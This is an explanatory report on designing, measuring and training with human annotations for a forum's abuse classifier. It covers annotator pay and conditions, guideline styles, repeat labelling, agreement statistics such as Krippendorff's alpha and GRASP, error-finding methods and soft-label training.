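Dias found Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, including on difficult subjects such as politics and floods. They had to judge 40 posts an hour, about 90 seconds each, and earned $3.50 for an hour completed successfully. They were short of time and guidance and often asked ChatGPT for the answer, so some of what Meta paid for as human judgement came from a chatbot. Similarly, one US rater said he was instructed to ask Google's own model, Gemini, when he didn't know an answer, because independent research took too long.

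Time limits can harm labels even when annotators don't use chatbots. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus said that a video to be checked for rule-breaking might last three hours while the task allowed five minutes, with no pay for extra time. The fastest answer is then that the video is fine. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, lists fatigue and satisficing (settling for the first passable answer) among the things that shift annotators' responses over time. Xu and Jurgens add that poor working conditions can make people less consistent and so inflate disagreement on detailed labels. This is a particular problem for a team that keeps disaggregated labels, because a hurried annotator's mistakes can look like a minority opinion.

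These accounts do not compare labels made under good and bad terms, so they can't tell the forum's company how much accuracy it would gain by paying more. They do explain why a low price per comment may be a false economy. The company can write better terms into its contract with the annotation firm:

- Pay by the hour, including training, tests, waiting and skipped comments.
- A daily limit on reading abuse, with counselling from someone who does not report to the firm.
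- A named person who takes any decision to suspend an annotator, gives reasons and hears an appeal.
- The client's name and the purpose of the labels, with freedom to discuss pay and instructions with other annotators.

The company should also check payslips, since it has no other way of knowing whether the money arrives.

### Recruiting people who can recognise the problem

Annotators' experience can change what they see in a comment, though crowdsourcing platforms tend to treat annotators as interchangeable. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related posts differently from academics. Other researchers asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. For the forum, former moderators and people who have received threats are likely to notice a coded warning that others would read as small talk. Demographic categories are a less reliable guide.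 Xu and Jurgens report that they do not consistently explain how people label in tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

People with the right knowledge may have no experience with annotation software. *Designing Classifact* (Waisvisz, 2026) presents a platform on which non-specialists can set up labelling tasks and choose annotators for their knowledge of the context. In workshops, users set up the task faster and produced more labels with it than with a commercial tool. However, conditions differed between the workshops, and Waisvisz leaves label quality to a later study.

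### Asking for a judgement or applying a rule

Before writing instructions, the team has to decide whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines descriptive if they invite personal judgement and prescriptive if they enforce one view. In hate-speech annotation, for example, descriptive labels show which people find which comments hateful, as a detailed survey would. Prescriptive labels suit a company that has to apply one policy to everybody. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset builders have never chosen between the two. Without that choice, the labels neither record an interpretable range of opinions nor apply a policy consistently.

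One experiment compared descriptive and prescriptive annotation by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines.

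On average, any two members of the prescriptive group gave the same answer 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% in the descriptive group. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. The control group agreed on only 72.5%, so the official-sounding question and short definition did not increase agreement. A busy team might write instructions like the control group's, and it would then collect personal opinions and mistake them for applications of its policy.

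High agreement shows only that annotators understood the rule in the same way, and 20 people can consistently apply a bad definition. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule may leave out the views of marginalised people, though a written rule lets others see it and object. On the forum, the targets' veto over the definition of abuse takes effect at this point.

The forum needs prescriptive guidelines for its training labels, because moderators have to treat all posters alike. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) makes the same choice for content moderation. The team can still ask a separate group of annotators the descriptive question about a few hundred comments. If people who have received threats keep being frightened by comments that count as harmless under the rule, the team has a reason to reconsider the rule. It should store the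 two sets of answers separately, because a "no" means something different in each.

Errors in prescriptive guidelines can go unnoticed because the dataset usually records each label but not the rule behind it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. If the team later finds that its rule about sarcasm was badly worded, it can review only the comments labelled using that rule.

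### Pilots, doubts and reasons

A pilot on about 100 comments, with a dozen annotators on full pay, will expose most of the unclear wording. The team should include difficult comments as well as typical ones, and discuss disagreements with the annotators instead of guessing at the causes. It should also time the work and base its schedule on the slower, careful readers. If they need 70 seconds to read and label a comment with its surrounding thread, they can label about 50 an hour, and a target of 120 would force them to skip the thread. Revising the instructions during a pilot wastes much less work than revising them later. One fact-checker in the US survey described projects that revised their instructions three or four times in quick succession, which wasted hundreds of hours of work.

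The answer options need as much care as the question. If annotators can choose only "abusive" or "not abusive", the data won't show which labels they were unsure about. They should be able to mark several answers that they could defend, or say that they are unsure. It helps to offer separate "unsure" options for missing context and for an unclear rule, because engineers can supply missing context by showing more of the thread but can fix an unclear rule only by rewriting the guideline.

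Annotators who are allowed to choose more than one label do not seem to overuse the option. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between people rather than from individuals who could not decide. To combine the responses, the researchers split each person's single vote equally among the labels they had chosen, then averaged the votes for each item.

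The annotators also explained their choices in their own words. In these explanations, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that for about 13% of items, people who had chosen the same label had understood the text differently. The annotators' reasons for disagreeing also differed from those linguists had assigned. On the forum, two annotators might both mark a comment as abusive, one because of a swear word and the other because it mentions the school the councillor's children attend. A classifier that learns mainly from swear words would match both labels but miss the next comment that mentions the school without swearing.

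Writing reasons takes time, which the company has to pay for. The team could require a one-sentence reason whenever an annotator marks "unsure" or chooses several answers, and for a random tenth of the other comments.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers usually check whether annotators agree with each other, but rarely whether the same person labels an item the same way twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported such a check. In the paper's own test, annotators labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, including whether a text was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.2% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%.

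Only 16 of the 30 people who started completed both rounds of every task. The researchers had also picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary comments. However, an earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

In the offensiveness task, two different annotators disagreed about 32% of the time, and individual annotators disagreed with themselves about 26% of the time. If everyone had the same underlying opinion but wavered, two people would disagree about as often as one person does with herself. Wavering could therefore account for most of the disagreement on these difficult items, and a team that attributed all of it to differences in perspective would be reading too much into its data.

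Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would also reveal why annotators disagree. They expected an item to be a matter of opinion if each annotator answered consistently but annotators differed from each other, and ambiguous if annotators also contradicted themselves. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories did not match the pattern of agreement, and the experts agreed poorly with each other. Repeating items can therefore measure how much annotators waver, but the team still has to ask them for reasons to find out why.

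For the forum, the team could show each annotator about one comment in 20 again after two weeks. Many projects repeat items within the same session, when people may remember their first answer. The firm should not suspend anyone over these results, because an honest annotator can change her mind about a hard comment. To catch people who click at random, the firm can use comments with an obvious answer.

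The check works only if the team can match both answers to the same person, which is one reason to give each annotator a permanent anonymous number. The team should also store the date, time taken and guideline version with each label, so that it can tell whether an annotator's answers changed because she was tired or because the instructions had changed.

### Letting annotators change the guidelines

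The annotators whom Miceli and colleagues observed received their instructions from above and had little chance to question the categories. In contrast, *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which participants could change them. In the project, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries labelled news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, for harmful and helpful reporting practices. Gao and colleagues drafted the categories from published reporting guidelines and told participants that the list was a starting point for them to change.

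At the opening workshop, in December 2024, 50 participants read articles in small groups, labelled them and discussed the results. They noticed problems that the organisers had missed, including six in an article the organisers had labelled as a demonstration. They also proposed new categories, such as one for grammar that hides who did the killing. Translation caused problems because the English example "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase historically used to excuse such murders. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English, paying participants $60 and group leaders $100.

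One group discussed an article that described a murder at length, in forensic detail. The existing label for irrelevant details covered only the victim's life, and the label for sensational language didn't fit either, because the problem was the amount of information, not its tone. But one participant, a researcher, said that the details of how the man had followed and threatened the woman had helped her, as a reader, recognise a pattern of control. The group concluded that the list needed a separate label for excessive detail. An annotator working alone with a fixed list would have had to pick the closest label even though it was wrong, and the organisers would never have learned that one was missing.

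After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles at home, about 15 each on average. They had a group chat for questions, a weekly hour to discuss articles and categories with the researchers, and a shared board where anyone could propose a change or read notes from a meeting they had missed. They found that the collection had too few examples of good reporting and looked for more. Each received $40, and those who labelled at least five articles received another $50 to $150.

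The method took months to do work that a platform might finish in a week, and some payments arrived late because the universities had no system for paying people around the world. The participants shared a political commitment, which made agreement easier than it would be between posters and moderators. The researchers set the pay rates themselves and turned the discussions into revised categories. The workshops improved the list of categories, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether the labels trained a better model.

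The forum's team can adopt the weekly hour and the shared board, and add a rule about who decides. Any annotator can post a proposal that names the guideline and the comments that caused the difficulty. Annotators and engineers discuss it in the paid weekly hour and approve or reject it jointly, as the forum's plan requires, and the team posts the decision and the reasons for it on the board within a week. If the change affects the definition of abuse, the targets' panel can veto it. The company must also make sure its contracts allow this. Appen's terms, for example, prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats.

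### One comment under two instructions

Suppose a user writes "someone should shut her up" below an article about the councillor's speech. Somebody else posted the name of her street earlier in the thread.

| | Poor instruction | Improved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators see | The comment alone | The article's headline and the thread, with the street name replaced by a note that someone posted an address |
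| Question | "Is this comment abusive?" | "Under the rules below, is this comment a possible threat, other abuse, or neither?" |
| Rules | None | 1. A call for physical harm is a possible threat, even as a joke. 2. A call to resign or lose an election is neither. 3. If a comment could mean harm or something milder, mark it as a possible threat when the thread reveals where the person can be found. |
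| Answers | Yes or no | One or more of the three, or "unsure" because of missing context or an unclear rule |
| Explanation | None | The number of the rule applied, and a sentence if unsure or choosing several answers |
| Pay | Per comment | Per hour |

Under the poor instruction, two of five annotators answer yes because they imagine someone being hurt. The other three think of a heated debate and answer no. The majority label is "not abusive", so the classifier learns to treat such comments as harmless. The annotators disagreed because they understood the question differently and couldn't see the thread that the comment's meaning depended on, not because anyone was careless.

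Under the improved instruction, three of the five annotators mark a possible threat and cite rule 3. A fourth marks both "possible threat" and "other abuse" because the comment is also demeaning. The fifth marks "unsure, unclear rule" and writes that "her" might mean a columnist mentioned in the previous comment. If the fourth annotator's vote is split equally between the two labels, "possible threat" gets 3.5 of the 4 votes from those who decided, or 87.5%. The team keeps the fifth answer separate because it concerns the rule, not the comment.

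The fifth annotator then posts a proposal on the board, since rule 3 doesn't cover comments whose target is uncertain. At the weekly hour, the group agrees to apply the rule if the comment could refer to anyone whose location appears in the thread. The targets' panel does not object, and the new wording goes into the next version of the guidelines. Because annotators recorded the rule behind each answer, the team can find every comment that someone decided or queried under rule 3, and it pays the annotators to reread them.

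## Measuring disagreement and uncertainty among annotators

When annotators label the same comment differently, the forum's team has to work out why. If three out of six vote "abusive", the rule may be badly worded, some annotators may have made mistakes, or the comment may frighten some people and not others. The team would rewrite the rule in the first case, correct the labels in the second and keep both answers in the third. The vote count is the same in all three, so the team also has to look at who disagreed, on which comments, and whether they would give the same answer again.

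### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator. On the forum, "someone should shut her up" is ambiguous in itself, which is a problem with the data. A rule that doesn't cover comments with an unclear target is a problem with the task. An annotator who has received threats may read the comment differently from one who hasn't, and fatigue may affect either one's judgment. These sources interact. The same comment can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another, so the team can't measure its difficulty once and reuse the result for every task.

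Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a way of separating these sources from survey research and psychological testing. They assume that annotator *i* has some underlying tendency to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t*, and split it into parts:

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is its difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting habits, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes between occasions, such as fatigue. Where people can reasonably disagree, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, in which δᵢⱼ is the annotator's own settled reading of the item. For example, two annotators differ in δ if only one of them considers sarcasm abusive, and in ρ if both consider it abusive but one regularly fails to notice it.

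If each person labels each item only once, the team can't tell a stable interpretation from a passing mood. Repeating comments and asking for written reasons can also help with this. The equation has no term for the effect of the task, because it describes answers to one fixed set of instructions. To measure that effect, the team has to give similar annotators different instructions for the same items, as Röttger and colleagues did with their three groups.

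### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose six annotators label each of four comments 1 if they personally find it abusive and 0 if they don't. The three in group A have received threats online, and the three in group B have not.

| Comment | Group A | Group B | Share answering "abusive" | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0% | 15 of 15 |
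| 3 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 50% | 6 of 15 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 50% | 6 of 15 |

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, averaged over the items. In the table, it is (100% + 100% + 40% + 40%) / 4 = 70%.

This measure is easy to understand but can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each flag five comments in a hundred at random, they will agree on about 90% of the comments without having read any of them. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The most flexible one in common use is Krippendorff's alpha:

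α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave different answers to the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled randomly among the items. In the table, Dₒ is 0.30. There are 24 labels, 12 of each kind, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 12 / (24 × 23), or 0.522. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 0.522, about 0.43. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means more disagreement than chance would predict. For ratings on a scale, researchers usually replace "same or different" with the squared distance between two ratings, so a gap between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as a gap between 1 and 2.

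Correcting for chance makes alpha sensitive to how common abuse is. Suppose two annotators disagree on 6 comments out of 100. If they label about half the comments as abusive, alpha is 0.88. If they label only one in twenty as abusive, the same six disagreements give an alpha of 0.37, because two people who rarely flag anything would seldom disagree even if they flagged comments at random. Most forum comments are harmless, so the team should report how many comments were flagged alongside alpha, and should not take a low score as proof of careless work.

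Researchers have often treated an agreement score of 0.6 as a pass mark, following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) consider fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced judgements on subjective topics. Agreement scores range from 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions, and typically from 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. They also criticise reporting no coefficient at all, as the creators of ImageNet and other widely used datasets did. They suggest having a second set of annotators label the same items, for instance in another city or with revised guidelines, and judging the first set's score against the second's.

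### Soft labels, entropy and personal doubt

Alpha describes a whole dataset, but for a single item the team can record a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition for models that predict disagreement and published soft labels alongside the individual answers. In one item, four annotators rated how close two questions about aliens were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, matches none of their answers, whereas the soft label keeps all four and gives each a weight of 25%.

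Entropy summarises how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

In this formula, pₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer *k*. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.65 bits when one annotator in six dissents, and 1 bit when two answers split the vote evenly. It does not depend on the order of the answers, so a comment with ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 1 and 2. It is also unreliable with few annotators. If one person in five would flag a comment, three annotators will all leave it unflagged about half the time, and the entropy will then be 0 even though people disagree about the comment.

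Nor does entropy reveal whether individuals are sure of their answers. The team can separate personal doubt from disagreement between people if it knows how likely each annotator is to give each answer, either because she has labelled the item several times or because she has stated her confidence. The total then divides exactly into two parts:

entropy of the group's average answer = average entropy of each person's answers + disagreement between people

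If six annotators would each call a comment abusive half the time, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it personal doubt. The total is also 1 bit if three would always flag the comment and three never would, but then all of it is disagreement between people. A project that collects one label per person has to treat every answer as firm, so it counts some doubt as disagreement. The repeat test by Abercrombie and colleagues suggests that this error can be large on hard items.

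### When a split follows group lines

Comments 3 and 4 have the same soft label and entropy, but only comment 3 divides the annotators by experience. Every annotator who has received threats finds it abusive, and nobody else does. On comment 4, each group is divided.

To measure the pattern across all four comments, the team can compute alpha within each group. Group A disagrees only on comment 4, which gives an alpha of 0.69, and group B gets the same score. The team then needs a matching score for agreement between the groups. For this, Wong and colleagues devised cross-replication reliability, which has the same form as alpha but compares only pairs with one member from each group:

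κₓ = 1 − Dₒ(A,B) / Dₑ(A,B)

Each comment has nine such pairs. None disagree on comments 1 and 2, all nine disagree on comment 3, and five disagree on comment 4. The observed disagreement is therefore 14/36, or 0.389. To calculate the expected disagreement, the team compares every label from group A with every label from group B, regardless of comment. Of these 144 pairs, 74 differ, which gives 74/144, or 0.514. Cross-replication reliability is therefore 1 − 0.389 / 0.514, about 0.24. Agreement within the groups is about 2.8 times as high as agreement between them.

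A low score between groups is hard to interpret on its own. Wong and colleagues show that even a perfect repetition of an unreliable labelling exercise has a low cross-replication score (κₓ), because annotators who disagree with their own group will also disagree with the other one. They therefore divide κₓ by the geometric mean of the two groups' within-group scores. The result would be 1 for a perfect repetition and is about 0.35 for the table.

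*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure for finding which groups of annotators have a distinct perspective. The procedure measures in-group cohesion, which is agreement among a group's members, and cross-group cohesion, which is their agreement with everyone else. The Group Association Index (GAI) is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, while an index below 1 means the reverse, which suggests that the category lumps together people with different views.

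A high index can arise by chance, especially in small groups. GRASP checks for this with a permutation test, which keeps each annotator's labels fixed, shuffles the demographic profiles among the annotators, and recomputes the index many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real profiles. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but labels are not independent when the same people label many items. Shuffling whole profiles avoids that assumption.

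With six annotators, no pattern can pass this test at the usual level of 0.05. There are only 20 ways to choose three people for group A, and swapping the names of the two groups gives the same index here. At least two of the 20 assignments therefore give the observed value, so a test that counts ties cannot produce a p-value below 0.1. Here four assignments give that value, because sorting the six people by their answers to comment 4 produces two groups that are as cohesive as A and B. The p-value is therefore 0.2. GRASP's formula counts only shuffles that go beyond the observed value, which makes little difference with thousands of annotators but would give a p-value of zero here.

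Labelling more comments would not lower this minimum, which depends on the number of annotators. With two groups of four, there are 70 possible assignments and the minimum falls to about 0.03. The team should treat comment 3 as a reason to recruit more people with experience of threats, not yet as evidence that they judge differently.

Researchers who test many groups will find some statistically significant results by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues mark which results survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

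### GRASP on two large datasets

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to two datasets labelled by unusually large and varied groups of annotators. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States judge conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, DICES-350, every annotator rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 annotators and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks with "yes", "no" or "unsure". For the GRASP analysis, a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe.

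The other dataset, D3, covers more countries but has fewer labels per item. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 social media comments were, from 1 to 5. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The researchers picked half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation. D3 therefore overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

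The table shows in-group cohesion, measured by alpha, and cross-group cohesion, measured by cross-replication reliability, for selected groups. The Sinosphere is the region that includes China.

| Group (number of annotators) | In-group | Cross-group | GAI | GAI significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: white men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes, after correction |
| DICES: Latina women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | Before correction only |
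| DICES: Black women (16) | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | Before correction only |
| DICES: white women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Before correction only |
| DICES: Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Before correction only |
| D3: Sub-Saharan Africa (530) | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes, after correction |
| D3: North America (551) | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes, after correction |
| D3: Western Europe (552) | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes, after correction |
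| D3: Indian cultural sphere (554) | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 | No |
| D3: Sinosphere (540) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | No |
| D3: Sinosphere, over 50 (104) | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes, after correction |

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant index, but combining gender with race did. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole dataset. A company that hired mostly white men as annotators would probably approve more of the chatbot's answers. White women had an index below 1, so an analysis that treated white annotators as a single group would have missed the difference between white men and white women.

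These results come from very small groups. The test is applied in whichever direction the index departs from the shuffled results, so about one group in ten would reach the 0.05 level by chance. Six of the 20 groups in DICES-350 reached it, compared with about two expected by chance, but only the result for the nine white men remained significant after correction. The lowest index, 0.31, was for the four multiracial women and was not significant.

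The ranking also depends on the measure of agreement. White annotators had a low alpha of 0.145, yet on average 74% of them chose their group's most popular answer, the highest share of any racial group. They mostly answered "safe", the common answer, and alpha discounts agreement that could easily happen by chance. A team should choose its measure before it sees the results, or report several.

In D3, annotators from most regions agreed more with each other than with annotators from other regions. But a group can have a high index even when its members agree little with each other. People over 50 in the Sinosphere have the highest index in the table, yet their in-group cohesion is only 0.137. Their index exceeds 2 because they agreed even less with everyone else. The index also doesn't show which group is stricter, so the team should also compare the share of comments that each group flags.

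D3 also shows that a label can depend on where annotators are recruited. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries rated it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions did not. A company that hired annotators in only one region would have recorded that region's answer as correct and seen no sign of the disagreement.

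D3's participants could answer that they did not understand a comment, and how often they did so varied between groups. Men gave this answer for about 3% of comments and women for about 5%. The rate was 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, and between 2% and 4% elsewhere, although all the comments were in English. Projects commonly discard such answers, as Davani and colleagues did for their main analysis, and so lose more data from some groups than from others.

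### Finding errors by assuming one true answer

Disagreement between groups can be legitimate, but annotators also make mistakes. The classic statistical method for finding unreliable annotators comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a fixed pattern of mistakes. This pattern is a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. One row might show that when a comment is truly abusive, a certain annotator marks it as abusive 80% of the time and as harmless 20% of the time. As Xu and Jurgens set out, the method looks for the confusion matrices *a* that make the observed labels *y* most probable:

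maximise Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

The inner sum runs over every possible true label *z* for item *i*, and the product runs over the annotators *j*. In practice, the software starts with initial estimates of the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses these error rates to improve the estimates, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

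Suppose abusive and harmless comments are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time marks a comment as abusive, while two who are right 60% of the time mark it as harmless. The odds that it is abusive are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method gives an 80% probability of abuse despite the majority vote. This works better than counting votes when the question has a factual answer and some annotators click at random.

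Assuming one true answer causes trouble when a minority knows more. If four annotators out of 20 recognise a coded threat and the rest don't, the method will probably label the comment harmless and rate the four as error-prone, which gives their answers less weight on other comments. In the six-person table, the method has no basis for deciding on comment 3, because the labels fit equally well whether the comment is abusive and group A is more reliable, or the comment is harmless and group B is more reliable.

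### Asking annotators to check their own answers

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling errors by having annotators review their own and each other's labels. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral"). They could choose several labels for each pair but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, all four saw every label and explanation without names, including their own, and judged whether the explanation made sense for the label, which produced 7,732 validity judgements.

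The researchers counted a label as an error unless at least one annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation on rereading. One item paired a sentence about newspaper inserts whose price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a sentence saying that they could cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted this reasoning. A third had written that the second sentence followed from the first, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected this answer. The fourth had chosen "contradiction" and also changed her mind, although two of her three colleagues accepted her explanation. Her label therefore counted as an error too, but a majority vote among her colleagues would have kept it.

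Annotators still accepted 1,712 of the 1,933 explanations they had written, or 89%, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that was an error by this definition. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed each label that its own annotator had rejected, so mistakes had caused a good part of the disagreement. Items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, and annotators had stood by these remaining labels on reflection.

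When the researchers instead kept only the explanations that a majority of the other annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. This rise is weaker evidence of quality, because removing unpopular answers raises agreement whether or not they are wrong. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one check, 92 failed only the majority vote, and the annotators who wrote them still accepted them. On the forum, such a vote could remove the readings that only targets of abuse recognise.

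Chew and colleagues analysed the same dataset statistically and found a similar contrast. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. This figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the annotations. But when they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

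VariErr's four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the share of errors may differ elsewhere. Annotators may also have abandoned a defensible answer after reading a colleague's more confident explanation. The procedure is slow, since each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. The forum's team could reserve it for a few hundred comments with high entropy, and ask annotators to judge their own explanations before they see anyone else's.

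### What groups reveal about individuals

A serious objection to using demographic categories in annotation is that a group's average may be a poor guide to any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Even if women on average rate a certain slur as more offensive than men do, many women will rate it lower than many men.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tested how much annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation helps a model predict their individual toxicity labels. The researchers started with a model that learned from each person's own past labels, then added a component shared by everyone in the same group. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. For women, the prediction score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. None of the differences between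 the models was statistically significant for any group.

Some of the same researchers returned to the question with a larger language model and five datasets, including DICES-350. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that adding annotators' age, gender, race and education to the model's input improved predictions for people whose labels were in the training data. An anonymous ID number for each annotator improved those predictions far more, and the demographic details were almost useless for new annotators. The gains from demographic details came mainly from annotators with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared. The model had apparently used the combination to identify the person, much as someone might use it to identify an annotator in a published file.

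Other results are less negative. In Fleisig and colleagues' *When the Majority is Wrong*, demographic details predicted individual ratings better than annotator ID numbers did. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their findings in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* but do not explain why. They also used a broad notion of toxicity, and they expect annotators' demographic groups to matter more for comments that attack those groups.

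Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, support this expectation. They analysed four datasets of harmful language, including D3, with a statistical model that allowed for differences among individual annotators and comments. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The effects of several characteristics depended on what a comment contained. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to explicitly hateful words, and women in D3 seemed to find slurs related to prostitution more offensive than men did.

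Many such effects may be specific to the people in the sample. When Maurer and colleagues randomly divided D3's annotators into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, an apparent finding about Hindu annotators probably resulted from how comments happened to be assigned. Teams that find a group difference should therefore check it with new annotators before changing a policy.

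Annotators can also be grouped by their moral values rather than by demographic category. Davani and colleagues sorted D3's participants into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about those values. One cluster had an index of 1.46, higher than any region's, while another had 0.75.

Groups of annotators can differ in important ways even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's answer. Suppose 60% of people who have received threats would flag a certain comment, compared with 40% of everyone else. Guessing a person's answer from her group would be right only 60% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But a team that hired only people who had received threats would usually record the comment as abusive, while a team that hired none of them would usually record it as harmless.

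The forum's team can therefore use group measures to decide whom to recruit and which comments to review again. It should not use them to guess how an absent person would have voted, or to discount an annotator who disagrees with her group. If more annotators confirm the split on comment 3, the team can take the comment to the targets' panel. People still have to decide whether the definition of abuse should cover the comment, because the measures show only that the groups disagree.

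## Training models on labels that disagree

The forum's team now has several answers for each comment, but to train a model, they must choose a target to move its output towards. This choice determines how much of the disagreement the model can learn.

| Training target | What the model can learn | What the team must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer | One label per item |
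| Soft label | How the answers split | Several labels per item |
| One output per annotator | Who gives which answer | Persistent annotator numbers and many labels from each person |
| Annotator embeddings | The same, for thousands of people | Persistent annotator numbers and a few labels from each person |
| Jury learning | How a chosen panel would vote | The same, plus any characteristic used to choose the panel |

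### Why a soft label changes the best prediction

A classifier's output *p* is the probability it gives to "abusive". Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the answer in the data. If *q* is the target, the loss for one comment is:

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Suppose seven of ten annotators mark a comment as abusive, and a model predicts the probability *p* that it is. A majority label sets the target *q* to 1, so the loss is −ln p, which is lowest when the model is certain (*p* = 1). A soft label sets *q* to 0.7. The slope of the loss is then −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at *p* = 0.7. A prediction of 0.99 now has a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7. The team doesn't need special software for this, because training on the ten labels one by one gives the same average loss.

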